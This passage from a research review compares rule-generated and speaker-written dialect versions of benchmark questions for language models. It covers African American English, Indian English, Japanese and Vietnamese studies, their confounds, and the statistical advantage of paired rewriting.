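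A more direct test is to compare rule-generated and speaker-written versions of the same questions. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The speakers could rephrase freely and add conversational fillers, but had to keep numbers, units and names. Another AAE speaker checked that each version sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information.

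On prompts that did not ask the models to reason step by step, their average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, lost 2.6 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.5. Llama 3 8B was the only model whose loss was not statistically significant. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Lin and colleagues then applied Multi-VALUE's rules to the SAE questions and tested five of the models with increasing densities of dialect features. The losses generally grew with density, which supports the rule-based benchmarks' finding that dialect grammar lowers scores. But for every model except Phi-3 Mini, even the densest rule-generated text lowered accuracy much less than the speakers' versions did. This is evidence against the proposal by Ziems and colleagues, based on their gold CoQA sets, to treat synthetic scores as a lower bound on performance with real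 speakers.

It is unclear how much of the extra loss comes from dialect, because the speakers also rewrote the instructions. For example, a request to "encode" the answer between two tags became one to "wrap that answer up" in them. In one programming task, GPT-4o interpreted "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and not as specifying the function's name. A correct function with the wrong name would presumably fail the automatic test.

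GPT-4o's results suggest that such effects can be large. Its accuracy fell by 11.6 points overall, or about 141 questions. Roughly 113 of those were planning questions, where its score on the 240 questions dropped from 78.3% to 31.2%. On the other three kinds of question, it lost about three points on average. When Lin and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, it scored 76.2% on the SAE planning questions and 66.2% on the AAE ones. The informal wording may have led GPT-4o to answer immediately instead of working out the schedule first. Having people rewrite the same prompts just as freely in casual SAE would show how much of the loss is due to dialect.

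Speakers can also change the correct answer by accident when rewriting an item. One logic item has the premise "All bears in zoos are not wild" and asks whether it follows that not all bears are wild. In the AAE version, the bears "ain't considered wild". Strictly, the conclusion no longer follows, because an animal can be wild even if people don't consider it wild.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the words that best distinguished the AAE prompts from the SAE ones. The frequency of these words predicted GPT-4o's losses only slightly better than the frequency of 12 well-known AAE forms (correlations of -0.32 and -0.26). They conclude that simple rules miss important features of the dialect, such as phrases with "up". But some of those phrases come from the instruction to "wrap it up", so they may partly reflect the test's format.

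In the same study, Lin and colleagues added random typos to the SAE questions until their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, exceeded that of the AAE versions. The larger models still did worse on AAE than on misspelled text of similar perplexity. A model's score on typos may therefore understate its trouble with dialect.

### Conversations from the United States and India

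Both versions of Lin and colleagues' questions started from the same SAE test. Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi built M-MD3 from conversations that had no standard original (*Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, 2024). The conversations came from *MD3* (2023), a collection of dialogues by English speakers in India, Nigeria and the United States. In each, one player describes a target word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it.

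Srirag and colleagues kept the American and Indian games in which the guesser succeeded, then hid the target word in each. A model had to supply the word (prediction) or choose it from a list of all the target words (selection). They also made two artificial sets, using Multi-VALUE to add Indian English features to the American conversations and GPT-4 to remove dialect from the Indian ones. The table shows accuracy before any training on the task.

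| Model and task | American | American with Indian rules | Indian | Indian with dialect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prediction | 67.8 | 60.0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4, selection | 78.8 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, prediction | 60.5 | 54.0 | 43.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, selection | 67.5 | 58.8 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5, prediction | 52.7 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-3.5, selection | 50.8 | 31.6 | 47.5 | 57.3 |

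Every model did worse on both the real Indian English conversations and the rule-made text than on the American conversations, but the size of the drop differed. On the prediction task, GPT-4 scored 7.8 points lower on the rule-made text and 22.2 points lower on the real Indian conversations. On the selection task, GPT-3.5 did far worse on the rule-made text than on real Indian English, which is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found for most models.

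The 22.2 points cannot all be attributed to dialect. Removing the dialect raised GPT-4's prediction score by only 0.2 points. The Indian games were also longer, averaging 6.8 turns against 4.1, and the Indian players knew the target words less well. One of them used idli, a South Indian breakfast food, to lead a partner to the singer Adele. A model can understand Indian English grammar well and still miss that connection.

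The artificial sets are also incomplete, because Srirag and colleagues left out conversations that GPT-4 summarized instead of rewriting and those on which Multi-VALUE failed. The four test sets therefore range from 131 to 311 games. With so few Indian conversations, sampling error alone is about eight points either way for some scores. The versions without dialect are also shorter on average (43 words against 57), which suggests that GPT-4 may have removed useful clues along with the dialect.

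Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models marginalize speakers of Indian English. That is a reasonable description of how well the models serve the two groups in this game, because an Indian player gets worse results whatever the cause. But the gap is much larger than the effect of dialect.

### Speech, fixed dialects and English resources

The rules for AAE and the ratings in eWAVE largely describe speech, but GLUE consists of writing. A person who drops "is" in conversation may keep it in a review or an email, so the rules can add features to a written text that its author would avoid.

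Scores also depend on whether a system receives dialect as text or speech. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, used sentences that speakers of 20 Japanese dialects had reworded and read aloud. They measured robustness as the score for translating a dialect into English divided by the score for standard Japanese. On one set of sentences, a Llama-based system had a BLEU ratio of 0.84 with transcripts and 0.70 with recordings. The standard Japanese recordings came from a speech synthesizer, while the dialect recordings came from people, so differences between the voices may explain part of the lower ratio with recordings.

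The choice of metric matters about as much. With BLEURT, which compares meanings instead of exact words, the ratio for the transcripts was 0.95, so the same translations lost 5% of their quality by BLEURT and 16% by the other metric. Mizumoto and colleagues prefer ratios to differences in points because differences depend on how well a model does on standard text, but ratios from different metrics aren't comparable either.

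Most of these benchmarks also treat a dialect as a fixed bundle of features. Multi-VALUE lets researchers adjust feature density, though, and the experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how this can be useful. Scores at several densities show how a model might handle light and heavy users of a dialect, whereas a single score represents only one invented speaker. Text written by people contains real variation, but only from the writers hired. Of Lin and colleagues' 13 writers, the 11 who gave details were aged 23 to 35, nine were men, and all had university degrees.

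Reliance on English limits the GLUE-based benchmarks more than it limits dialect research as a whole. In their survey, Joshi and colleagues found significantly more papers on Arabic dialects than on the dialects of any other language. But Multi-VALUE's method requires a feature atlas, a reliable parser and a test with known answers, and many languages lack at least one of these.

### Vietnamese dialects without rules

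For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), native speakers and long-term residents of six regions rewrote 400 items from Vietnamese tests of emotion recognition, inference and question answering, producing 2,400 dialect versions. As in Multi-VALUE's CoQA test, the passages stayed in the standard language.

Average performance across ten models fell by 2.8 points, but the change varied widely by region. Scores rose by 0.4 points for Northern Vietnamese, which is close to the written standard, and fell by 6.2 points for the dialects around Quang Binh and Hue in central Vietnam. A single score for "Vietnamese dialect" would not have shown this difference. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model tested, lost about one point on average.

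Vietnamese dialects differ in pronouns, particles and question words, which can determine a question's meaning. Mistral 7B's question-answering score fell from 54.3 to 30.5 on one central dialect. Multi-VALUE has no general word list, so a Vietnamese version built the same way would miss much of this variation. However, Tran and colleagues chose items rich in words that vary by region, so the score drops they report are probably larger than those on everyday questions.

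Their quality checks show how hard it is to preserve meaning even when no program does the rewriting. Reviewers judged that 72.1% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning, 21.4% partly preserved it and 6.5% did not preserve it. If the rewrites that failed stayed in the final test, they could account for much of the 2.8-point loss. They wouldn't easily explain why some regions lost so much more than others, unless they were concentrated in those regions.

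### The case for controlled rewriting

Natural text can't simply replace rewritten text, because in natural collections dialect comes with a particular author, topic and setting. *DialectLLM* used the International Corpus of English to test whether models could identify a writer's or speaker's variety, and it warns that a model could use places, currencies or even beliefs as clues. It took conversations for the other varieties but personal letters for American English, because the American part of the corpus had only written text. A model could therefore partly identify American English by recognizing a letter.

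Rewriting removes these differences because both versions have the same topic and the same original author. It also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 SAE questions correctly, and that rewriting them turns 6% of all the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The drop is 2 points. If b and c are the two shares of changed answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the drop is:

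√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n] = √[(0.06 + 0.04 − 0.0004) / 1,000] ≈ 1.0 point

With 1,000 questions in Standard American English and 1,000 different questions in dialect, the same accuracies would give a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference between them. This unpaired test would need more than three times as many questions to match the precision of the paired test.

Another advantage of rules over speakers is that researchers can apply one rule at a time. Lin and colleagues' AAE prompts show that free rewriting can lower scores more than grammar rules do, but each prompt changes grammar, vocabulary and tone together, so researchers can't tell from the scores which of these caused the loss.
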